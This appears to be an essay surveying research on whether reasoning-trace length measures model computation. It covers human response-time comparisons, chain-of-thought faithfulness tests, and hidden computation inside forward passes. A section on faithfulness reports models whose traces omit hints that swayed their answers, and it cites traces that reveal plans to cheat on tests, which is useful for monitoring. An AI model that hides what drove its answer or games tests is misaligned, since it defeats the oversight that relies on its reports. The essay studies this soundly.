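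The weakness of all such inferences is that different processes can take the same time. One person might compare the test digit with the list one item at a time, at 38 milliseconds each. Another might compare it with all the items at once, dividing a fixed capacity among them, so that six comparisons take six times as long as one. Both need 228 milliseconds for six digits. The psychologist James Townsend showed in the 1970s that serial and parallel processes can produce the same response times in this way. In neural network terms, the two people do the same total work with different serial depth, and we can't infer that difference from their response times.

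### Seven kinds of problem

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison of people with reasoning models in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They gave both the same problems, timed the people and counted the models' reasoning tokens. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the models' response times would have reflected the hardware more than the problems.

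The seven tasks were arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning (such as working out an order from comparisons), intuitive judgements about everyday causes, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. The main model was DeepSeek-R1, and five other open reasoning models showed similar patterns.

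*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, within a task, the correlation between R1's token count and people's average response time was 0.57 on average. Davidson gives the range as 0.34 to 0.89. Between tasks, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and ARC puzzles took the most of both.

The higher correlation is less informative because it is calculated from only seven task averages. A count that depended only on which task a problem came from could produce the same correlation without distinguishing a harder syllogism from an easier one. The average within-task correlation of 0.57 means that token counts and human response times share about a third of their variance. That is substantial for such different measures, but it leaves most of the variance unexplained.

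### Averages and single decisions

Davidson tested whether the relationship extends to judgements with no correct answer. He showed each of 1,854 people 15 pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. The posts varied in topic, author, replies, likes and which slur, if any, they contained. The choice is easy when only one post contains a severe slur, but harder when both contain the same one, because people have to weigh the other details.

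This design is stronger than most because it sets difficulty in advance rather than inferring it from errors or times. People took about 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur. The models also wrote more, by 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 306% for Qwen 3.5 9B.

For single decisions, trace length and response time correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged both over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Without the combinations in which both slurs were the same, it was still 0.72 to 0.88.

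Averaging can produce such a rise without any change in how closely people and models resemble each other. A single response time also reflects reading speed, attention and hand movement. Suppose the combination of slurs accounts for 4% of the variance in single response times and the rest is noise. A count that tracked the effect of the combination perfectly would then correlate at √0.04 = 0.20 with single times. Davidson had about 970 decisions per combination. Averaging that many nearly removes the noise, so the same count would correlate at about 0.99 with the averages.

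These two figures are *noise ceilings*, the highest correlations that any predictor could be expected to reach given how reliable the data are. Researchers often estimate reliability by splitting the participants into two random groups, correlating the groups' averages, and correcting for the smaller group size. The ceiling is the square root of the result. A correlation of 0.18 can therefore be close to the best possible for single decisions, while a correlation of 0.85 can leave room for improvement if the averages are very reliable.

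Even if a low ceiling accounts for the weak correlation, the length of a single trace is weak evidence that the model found that pair hard. Suppose a model writes 51% more on average for hard pairs, as Gemini did, and the traces for each kind of pair typically vary by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. A randomly chosen easy pair will then have a longer trace than a randomly chosen hard pair nearly a third of the time. Davidson suggests using trace length to find difficult cases for human review. That could work for sorting thousands of posts, where some mistakes are acceptable.

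### Taking out the length of the question

People take longer to answer long questions because there is more to read. A model generates no reasoning tokens while processing a question, but it may generate more afterward if the question is long, because there is more to cover. Token counts and response times could therefore rise together just because some questions contain more words.

In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) removed this effect statistically. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for something. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Participants decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The study had 160 such items, and each of the 120 participants answered 40. Question length alone correlated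 with response time at 0.67.

A partial correlation measures what two quantities still share after a third has been taken into account:

partial *r* = (*r*<sub>xy</sub> − *r*<sub>xz</sub> × *r*<sub>yz</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>xz</sub>²) × (1 − *r*<sub>yz</sub>²))

Here *x* is the token count, *y* the response time and *z* the length of the question. Suppose the correlation between token count and response time is 0.50, and the correlation between token count and question length is 0.40. With Arthur's 0.67 for response time and question length, the partial correlation is 0.34. If the correlation between token count and response time were 0.27 instead, the partial correlation would be about zero, because question length would explain the whole relationship.

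For the seven reasoning models, the partial correlations ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, so part of the relationship between reasoning length and human response times remains after the controls. The relationship may not require special training for reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model but was told to think step by step, reached 0.20. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.33, but the difference between the two was too small for the study to confirm.

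Arthur also ran three models many times with random sampling and averaged the token counts. For GPT-OSS-20B, the partial correlation rose from 0.41 for one run without random sampling to 0.55 for the average of 25 runs, and it took 19 runs to become stable. Averaging may not explain the whole increase, because the sampling method changed along with the number of runs. Still, a measure that needs 19 runs to stabilize describes how a model tends to treat an item, and any single run can differ from it.

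### Judgements about invented words

The relationship between reasoning length and human response times largely disappeared in a task where people rely on the sound and spelling of words. In *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026), Italian speakers judged the meaning of pseudowords, which are made-up strings that look like Italian words. In one experiment, participants saw a real word such as "alcolismo" and chose which of two pseudowords was closer to it in meaning. In the other, they saw a pseudoword and chose between two real words. Each experiment had 50 items and 60 participants.

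The researchers compared the response times with the number of reasoning tokens used by DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, each with two different prompts. The eight correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.28. Only the highest passed the usual test of statistical significance, and it did so narrowly. If there were no real relationship, eight independent tests would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. The researchers conclude that their results don't support a general correspondence between token use and human processing demands on such tasks.

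With 50 items, a study can easily miss a true correlation of 0.2 or 0.3, so these results don't conflict much with the weaker ones for abductive reasoning. There was also less reason to expect token counts to match human response times, because the models' choices agreed with people's only slightly more often than chance, if at all. When o4-mini answered each item three times, all three answers agreed on 16% to 32% of the items, depending on the experiment and prompt, compared with 25% expected from coin flips. The pseudowords may have given the model little to reason about, in which case its token counts would not reflect how hard people found each item.

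### Successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle

Correlations across problems also can't show when people and models keep going or give up. To find out, Wang (2026) reanalysed De Varda and colleagues' data in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*. On the 400 ARC puzzles, trace length had rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 with human time, so models tended to write more about the puzzles that took people longer.

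Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones. Pooled across models, failed attempts had longer traces than successful ones. The ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for the models as for people. At comparable lengths, the models' failed traces also contained more words such as "wait" and "actually" than their successful traces.

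Records of what people did on screen suggest one reason for the difference. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. Some people seem to have given up early, while others worked for a long time and still got the puzzle wrong. A short human response time can therefore mean either that the puzzle was easy or that the person gave up.

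The same contrast appeared on the intuitive problems. The relational problems gave no clear result, because each model made only five to eight errors and the direction of the models' effect depended on the analysis. The model data are also limited because each model tried each puzzle only once. Wang therefore compared different models on the same puzzle, whereas persistence concerns repeated attempts by one model. A model that is bad at a kind of puzzle may both write more and fail.

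### Human time and the order of layers

Jennifer Hu, Michael Lepori and Michael Franke (2025) compared human processing over time with processing across a model's layers in a single forward pass. They tested 20 open models in six domains, measuring how predictions changed from layer to layer. These measures predicted people's accuracy and response times better than the final output alone did. On questions where people would be torn between two answers, predictions from the middle layers often favoured the tempting wrong answer before shifting to the correct one in later layers.

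Kuribayashi and co-authors (2025) found a similar ordering for reading. Predictions from early layers better matched quick measures, such as how long the eyes rest on a word, while those from later layers better matched slower ones, such as a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

These results concern the order in which information becomes readable, and they share the problems of lens readings. They don't show that a network does more computation on words that slow people down. An ordinary transformer runs the same layers for every word, however long people take to read it.

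### Trace length as a latency in test theory

Psychometricians, who design and analyse tests, have their own way of using response times. In a model that Wim van der Linden introduced in 2007, accuracy depends on a person's ability and a question's difficulty, while time follows a separate formula:

log(time) = time the question demands − speed of the person + chance variation

Xu and co-authors' Latency-Response Theory (2025) applies this approach to language models, using the length of the written reasoning in place of response time. It estimates each model's ability and speed, and the correlation between the two. If they are correlated, reasoning length helps to estimate ability more precisely from the same number of questions. The correlation was strongly negative on all the benchmarks they tried, meaning that more capable models tended to be "slower", or to write more.

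This is consistent with the finding that longer answers to a given problem tend to be wrong more often. A capable model may write more than a weak one on every question and still write its longest answers to the questions it gets wrong.

The formula improves on raw token counts because it separates a model's general wordiness from the length a question requires. But this wordiness, labeled "speed", doesn't measure effort. If a developer trained a model to repeat every sentence, the formula would give it a lower speed. Any other quantity that correlates with ability would also improve precision, so the gain in precision isn't evidence that length measures computation.

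### Similar processing or shared difficulty

The correlations may arise because people and models process problems in similar ways, or because harder problems take more work for both, even if their methods differ. A mechanical calculator that turns a wheel for every digit and a person adding with a pencil both take longer on longer sums, although they work quite differently.

Hu and Wang report that De Varda and colleagues, in their replies to critics, say the similarity lies in how effort is allocated and make no claim about shared algorithms. De Varda told MIT News that the models' internal computations probably don't take place in language, since their reasoning traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. The critics' stronger objection is that token counts may not respond to difficulty in any interesting sense.

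Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, changed the length of GPT-OSS-120B's traces on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the traces entirely. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. They also report that the model used similar numbers of tokens to add one-digit and two-digit numbers, while people took longer to add two-digit numbers. They suggest that the models learned from examples in which harder problems had longer solutions, and reproduce that pattern.

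The experiment is good evidence that the model didn't need most of those tokens to answer. It doesn't refute the correlation, because an unnecessary trace can still be longer for harder problems. There is also some evidence against the explanation from training examples. Hu and Wang cite an earlier study in which models trained to imitate another model's traces matched human times less well than the original, with an average correlation of 0.34 instead of 0.64. If copying long solutions were enough, the imitators should have done better. Simple recall is also less likely in Davidson's task, because the posts were new and similar in length. He allows, though, that models may have learned in general to write more about close comparisons.

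Hu and Wang ran two GPT-OSS models at three reasoning levels and found that the match with human response times stayed almost the same. They take this as a sign that the models acquired the match in training. The result supports that conclusion less than it appears to, because the setting hardly changed the length of the arithmetic traces, and even doubling every trace would not change a correlation between logarithms.

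The paper's most specific evidence for a deeper similarity comes from carrying in addition. People were slower on sums with a carry when the numbers appeared as numerals, but not reliably slower when they appeared as words, and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts followed the same pattern. However, a significant effect in one format and a nonsignificant one in the other doesn't establish that the effects differ. A carry also adds a step for anyone who adds column by column, so shared difficulty could explain the matching pattern.

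The evidence fits the second reading better. Davidson changed the difficulty and both measures rose, which is enough to produce a correlation whatever the two systems have in common. Wang's comparison also supports this reading, because people and models agreed only weakly on which puzzles took more work and differed in which attempts they prolonged. A test in Sternberg's style would be a stricter check on the first reading. Researchers could vary the number of digits and the number of carries together, and check whether the two effects combine in the same way in human times and token counts. If they didn't, that would be evidence against similar processing, at least for addition, but even a match would not show that people and models go through the same steps, for the reason Townsend gave.

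## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Vankov and colleagues' experiment showed that a model can write many tokens that its answers don't need. A step count measures the computation a model uses to reach its answer only if the counted steps contribute to that answer, so researchers change the written steps and check whether the answer changes.

A trace is *faithful* if it reports the process that produced the answer. A trace can affect the answer without being faithful. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours option C. The model may write out a calculation that it uses, but leave out that the professor's opinion led it to choose that calculation. A sentence in the trace can also be accurate but unnecessary, for instance if it states a fact the model would have used anyway.

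### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed several tests that later studies adapted. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a model with 175 billion parameters and collected 100 traces per question, averaging four sentences each.

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" used four tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, or trace. The first test cut the trace off after each sentence in turn and prompted the model for an answer. If the answer stops changing after the first sentence, the rest of the trace is probably *post-hoc*, written after the conclusion was settled. The second test inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. In the third, a language model reworded the beginning of the trace without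 seeing the question, to check whether the exact phrasing carried hidden information. The fourth replaced the trace with dots.

| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
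| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

*The last two columns are averages over all the places where the researchers cut the trace or inserted a mistake.*

Answers to algebra problems often depended on the written steps, while answers to easy science questions hardly did. On LogiQA, the steps changed many answers without making them much more accurate overall, so accuracy alone would not have shown how much the answers depended on the steps. Rewording the steps made little difference to accuracy on almost all the tasks, so the choice of words probably didn't carry hidden information that helped the model answer.

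Dependence on the written steps also varied with the model. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than that of the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, dependence fell as models got larger and as the sums got easier, probably because the models could do more of the computation within a forward pass. Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to observe the model's reasoning, and they say each test can rule out one kind of unfaithfulness but doesn't prove that a trace is faithful.

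### Influences that a trace leaves out

Miles Turpin and co-authors (2023) tested faithfulness by changing the prompt instead of the trace. They added biasing features, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the traces contained no mention of them.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this idea to reasoning models. The researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace is not necessarily more complete.

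Young repeated the test with 12 open models and found that the rate of acknowledging hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also depended on the type of hint, falling to 35.5% for hints that relied on the model's tendency to be consistent. These figures depend partly on who or what judges whether a trace acknowledges a hint. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Reasoning models seem to mention such influences significantly more often than other models, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025).

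The hint test detects whether a trace omits the hint, but not whether the steps in the trace contributed to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues on this ground that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. To test traces that fail the hint test, the paper replaces each one with three dots and keeps the hinted question. If the answer changes, the trace had affected it despite omitting the hint.

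This is a fair objection to treating every omission as proof that the trace had no effect on the answer. But if editing the trace changes the answer, that only shows that the trace mattered, not that it described the model's reasoning accurately. Someone checking for hidden influences also needs to know about the hint, even if the rest of the trace was useful.

Baker et al. (2025) offer a less demanding defence. According to Young, they argue that traces can be very informative for monitoring even if they don't fully reflect the internal computation. For example, a trace that reveals a plan to cheat on a test is useful even if it doesn't explain how the model came up with the plan. Traces can therefore be useful to monitors even if the number of steps is a poor measure of computation.

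### Which sentences matter

Reasoning models write far more than four sentences, and testing the whole trace doesn't show which parts matter. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) examined 20 traces that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model wrote for ten hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences. They tested a sentence's effect on the answer in two main ways.

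Two experiments measured how much each sentence of a model's written reasoning affected its answer. The first interrupted the model before and after each sentence and made it answer immediately, 100 times at each point. Calculations changed the distribution of answers most. The second removed a sentence and had the model continue from that point 100 times, using only the continuations that began with a different idea. By this measure, plans and expressions of doubt mattered more than calculations.

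One of their problems shows why the tests can disagree. It gives the number 66666 in base 16 and asks how many binary digits it has. The model first headed towards 20, since each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. A sentence such as "let me check the first digit" would hardly change an immediate answer, because the model hasn't checked anything yet. But it could greatly change the eventual answer by leading to the calculation that reveals the mistake. Once that sentence is written, the model will probably do the calculation in almost every continuation, so the calculation itself scores low on the second test.

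Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The average correlation between these effects and those from the second method was only 0.20. The researchers consider this substantial because the methods measure partly different things and one is noisy. Still, the correlation is too weak for either method to replace the other.

Deleting a sentence once may not remove its content, because models often write the same idea again later in the trace. *Thought Branches* (2025) points this out and therefore also measures a sentence's importance when its content is absent from the entire continuation.

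Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to give credit to steps that duplicate others. Their True-Thinking Score is

score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Necessity is how much the model's confidence in its final answer changes when the researchers slightly alter the numbers in one step. Sufficiency is the same change when they have also altered the numbers in all the earlier steps. For example, if step 8 repeats a calculation from step 5, altering step 8 might lower the model's confidence only from 95% to 94% when the earlier steps are intact, but from 70% to 10% when they have been altered too. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.305, whereas necessity alone is only 0.01.

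On competition problems from the MATH dataset, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when they gave it traces without the lowest-scoring half of the steps.

These percentages may be too high, because the researchers make the model answer right after the step they are testing. The model may be unable to give the final answer after step 3 of 50, whether or not step 3 is correct. The score would then be close to zero even if every later step built on step 3. This could also help explain why later steps had higher scores on average.

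Their training experiment is better evidence of waste. After training on 300 shortened traces, Nemotron3-Nano-30B still solved 88% of the MATH problems, but used 488 tokens on average instead of 732. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but about 67% is what remained.)

### Fewer words with the same plan

Some studies shorten a trace as the model writes it, which avoids giving the model an edited text. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, made a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters much less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however". Accuracy on the MATH-500 problems stayed nearly the same, and responses were about 1,000 tokens shorter. They also found that inserting a single "wait" made the model about 100 times as likely to write another within the next 20 tokens. Some of these words may therefore be repetition rather than a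 sign of a new reason for doubt.

This result may not contradict the finding that expressions of doubt are among the most influential sentences. A sentence can be influential without being helpful if it turns right answers into wrong ones as often as the reverse. The model could still check its work using other words. The result also comes from one small model, which often ran out of space because it kept reconsidering.

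Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, compared content and length more directly, using 25 models. They had each model answer the same questions many times, then paired a shorter trace with one that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden.

For models trained independently to reason, the longer traces were 0.5 percentage points less accurate on MATH-500, which is practically no difference. For DeepSeek's smaller R1 models, they were 1.9 points more accurate. The amount of extra restatement and elaboration didn't differ between pairs where the longer trace did better and pairs where it did worse, but the amount of extra checking did, at least for some models. The comparison suggests that once a trace contains a workable plan and its steps, more words usually add little.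 It doesn't show that the shorter traces were unnecessary.

In a second experiment, Wang and Reid gave models short and long versions of the same reasoning, hiding the numbers so that the models couldn't copy the answer. The longer versions typically improved accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. In a related test, padding the short version with irrelevant text improved accuracy little or not at all. Longer explanations therefore seem to help because of their content, although Wang and Reid acknowledge that different words could also support different internal computations.

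### Logical depth and the effect of deletion

A theoretical definition can also separate the length of a text from the work needed to produce it. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett defined the *logical depth* of an output as, roughly, the running time of the shortest program that produces it. More precisely:

depth = the shortest running time among programs at most δ bits longer than the shortest one

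Here δ is a small allowance. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program can print it quickly. A million random digits are also shallow, because their shortest program is long enough to contain the digits and only has to print them. The state of a simulation after a billion steps can be deep, if a short program can describe the simulation but has to run every step. Without the limit on program length, every string would be shallow, because a program could just store the output.

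*Time-for-Accuracy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to written reasoning by measuring the depth of an answer relative to its question. The sum of 32 numbers may have only two digits, but finding it takes a series of additions. The definition is hard to apply to a single short answer, because a program that just prints "24" is itself very short, so it may fall within the allowance and make the answer shallow. To exclude such lookup, the researchers assume that the model uses one reusable procedure for many questions.

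Logical depth is also impossible to compute in general, so they propose a practical substitute called *Effective Logical Depth*. For each step, an experimenter deletes it and checks whether a correct answer becomes wrong. Averaging over many problems gives a rate ρ(*t*) for step *t*, and

effective logical depth = ρ(1) + ρ(2) + … + ρ(*T*)

where *T* is the number of steps. (The full formula also has a scaling constant, which one can set to 1.)

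Consider a trace of ten steps that leads to a correct answer:

| Steps | Content | Effect of deleting one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 and 9 | Calculations the answer needs | The answer becomes wrong |
| 3 and 7 | The same subtotal, worked out twice | None, because the other copy remains |
| 5, 6, 8 and 10 | Restatements and comments | None |

The trace has ten steps and an effective logical depth of four. But deleting steps 3 and 7 together might also make the answer wrong. The answer would then depend on five different calculations, although the deletion count includes only four.

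The name is also misleading, because the measure counts necessary steps rather than the length of a chain. If the four calculations don't depend on one another, a program could do them all at once, so the serial depth would be lower than four. The measure also counts only deletions that make a correct answer wrong, so a wrong answer's trace always scores zero, however much the answer depended on it.

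Wang and colleagues first tested the theory on sums of up to 32 small numbers, with Llama-3.1-8B writing a running total after each one. For 32 numbers, the model was correct 57.6% of the time with these written steps and 1.2% without them. When the researchers gave it the first four totals and allowed no further steps, it got none right. This shows that the model needed more than those four written steps for these sums.

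Their next experiment is less informative about individual steps. The researchers call it a deletion test, but they hid the chosen step and all the later ones, then asked the model to finish. With 32 numbers, the model failed 53% of the time when the hidden part began near the start and 12% when it began in the last third. The difference is unsurprising because hiding an early step leaves many more additions to redo.

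The researchers did delete single steps from human-written solutions to GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. When the model saw the question and the rest of the solution, deleting any one of the first five steps made about 19% to 22% of previously correct answers wrong. These five rates add up to about 1.0, so on average only about one of those steps was necessary. When the researchers left out the question and asked the model to extract the answer from the remaining text, the rates added up to about 1.6. Both sums are rough because later steps exist only in longer solutions. The number of necessary steps therefore depends on how the experimenter has the model use the solution.

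### How the tests can mislead

A model may give the same answer after someone deletes a written calculation, even if it used that calculation in the original run. It may do the calculation internally only because the written step is missing. The result may also appear elsewhere in the text. If someone deletes "17 × 6 = 102" but the next step is "102 + 8 = 110", the model can read 102 there and carry on as before.

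An edit can also make a step look more important than it was, because the edited trace is unlike anything the model would normally write. Wang and colleagues tested this by either deleting or masking the first two steps of GSM8K solutions. Deleting them lowered accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, but masking them, which kept the format, lowered it by only 5.3. Keeping the format therefore removed about 70% of the drop, which suggests that the broken format was the main cause, although Wang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the missing computation.

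The location of the answer can have an even larger effect. Many benchmark solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the last third of GSM8K solutions and gave them to Qwen 2.5-3B, which lowered its accuracy by 76 percentage points. When he removed the answer line first, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer, so the large drop did not show that the last steps were essential. Without the answer line, the model could usually work out the answer from the question and the earlier steps.

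Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% for one with 32 billion. This problem may be much smaller in the largest models, though his tests stopped at 32 billion parameters. He recommends testing the model on the question alone, noting where the solution states the answer, and corrupting every part of the solution, not just one. The first check matters because a model that can answer without the solution will seem unaffected by any damage to it.

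Researchers can also avoid editing the text by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's internal state partway through the trace. If the probe succeeds at sentence 10 of 100, the other 90 sentences may be post-hoc. But the early prediction may also reflect a tentative guess that the model would have corrected if the later steps had gone differently. Like a lens reading, a successful probe shows that the state contains information about the answer, but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

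Garcia probed models while they were generating their traces and found that they committed early to the final answer in fewer than 5% of cases. But when models read a finished solution, they often just followed the stated answer. Many editing tests give the model a finished text, so they may show how it reads a solution rather than how it finds an answer.

### Training on wrong traces

A model can also benefit from writing a trace that doesn't fit the problem. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on traces from the wrong mazes, it did about as well as one trained on the right traces and far better than one trained without traces. Good performance evidently didn't require each entry to have the correct meaning.

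The entries may still have been useful. The model may have used them in a way unrelated to what they appear to describe, or training on traces may have helped it learn to find paths. A deletion test on the wrong-trace model could help distinguish these explanations. If deleting entries made the model fail, its answers would depend on them even though they describe a different maze. The number of entries would then give some indication of how much computation the answers depend on, but it would be a mistake to read the entries as steps in solving the maze.

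Wang and Reid cite similar evidence from prompts. In a 2024 study by Jin and co-authors, worked examples with incorrect reasoning still helped models if the examples were long enough. But examples also change how a model writes its own solution, so a model that saw a long incorrect example may have written long, correct steps itself. The study is therefore weaker evidence than the maze experiment that the content of a model's own steps doesn't matter.

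## Computation that leaves no written step

A count of written steps can be too high, because some steps don't affect the answer, or too low, because a model can do several operations within a forward pass and write down only the result.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, completes "36+59=" with 95 without writing any reasoning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how it reaches this answer. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts, made of 30 million *features*, components that often respond to a recognisable property of the text, such as a number ending in 9. They then mapped which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

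The map shows two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other works out the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Neither pathway gives the answer alone, but together they point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The map for that conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. The explanation has three sequential steps, which match neither the number nor the arrangement of the internal operations. But the model wrote this explanation after its answer, so the answer can't have depended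 on it.

The table feature also affects the model's output. It is active in some journal citations, where the model has to work out a year from a volume number. When the researchers swapped it for the feature that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The example shows that such hidden computation exists but not how common it is. The researchers published successful cases, and their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

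Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating this helix, much like turning a clock hand. The research company Goodfire describes an addition module that computes several remainders at once. For 6 + 8, it computes that the sum leaves remainders of 0, 4 and 4 when divided by 2, 5 and 10, respectively. These accounts partly overlap, since a number's last digit is its remainder after division by 10. In all of them, the model performs several internal operations to produce one written result.

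### Two facts in one pass

Questions that combine two facts make hidden steps easier to find because the intermediate result has a name. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Researchers call each link a hop and the middle item, Texas, the bridge. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas inside Haiku, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they suppressed these features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

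The same map also showed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas, so a correct answer alone doesn't show that a model took both hops. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer correctly because it saw her name and "United States" in the same texts. They exclude questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

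A model may identify the bridge too late to use it. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) reported that lower layers identify the bridge and upper layers use it to find the answer. If the bridge becomes available only near the top, the remaining layers may not contain the second fact. To test this, the researchers copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. That figure counts a question as corrected if any tested pair of layers worked, so sending every state back by the same fixed route, roughly as a looped model does, might help less.

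Later work supports part of this explanation. In the failed cases that *Back Attention* (2025) analysed, the model picked up information about the bridge at layer 28. The kind of knowledge needed for the second hop is spread over layers 20 to 31, so most of it was in layers the model had already passed, and the model tended to answer with the bridge itself. In a model that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examined, the logit lens showed the bridge clearly by layer 5, where the second hop began. However, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether hops generally follow the order of the layers.

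*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) offers a different explanation. In its experiments, models failed to combine two invented facts they had learned separately, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. When a model learns who Russ's spouse is, it learns to produce her name. To look up her birthplace, it needs her name as an input, and the internal form it learned for producing the name may not work for looking up facts about her. If this is right, adding layers won't necessarily help, but writing the name down would, because the name then enters the network as an ordinary token.

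*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, with reasoning turned off, on questions that chain together up to six facts, after checking that each model could answer every fact in a chain on its own. When the three main models (from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families) had to recall the facts, they combined two facts 37% to 64% of the time and four facts at most 12% of the time. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, they combined two facts every time and three at least 94% of the time, but the best model combined six only 29% of the time.

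The number of hops doesn't determine the difficulty, though. In a second test, the prompt listed the connections of a random network of 50 to 60 points, and the same models named a point exactly two hops from a given one only 9% to 40% of the time. Each relation in the fact chains has a single value, but in the network a model has to choose among several connections and rule out points that are only one hop away.

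Training also matters. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said which three others were born in the same years, and asked when one of those others was born. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The best models were right about half the time, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text erased most of their advantage over guessing.

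The number of layers limits the number of reasoning hops but doesn't determine how many a model can do. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) found that a trained transformer learned to take one hop per layer, which requires *k* + 1 layers for *k* hops. Another method needs fewer layers, but training tended not to produce it.

### What extra positions add

A model can also do hidden computation at tokens that have no relevant content. Filler tokens are ordinary tokens, such as dots, placed between the question and the answer. Pause tokens are special tokens that developers add to the vocabulary for this computation. Each filler or pause token gives the network another position at which to run all its layers and store results that later positions can read through attention.

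They don't give it a longer serial chain. Suppose an 80-layer model answers a question directly, after 100 dots, or after 100 tokens of written reasoning:

| Before the answer | Positions processed, from the end of the question | Longest possible chain of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 80 |
| 100 dots, fixed in advance | 101 | 80 |
| 100 tokens of reasoning, each building on the last | 101 | 8,080 |

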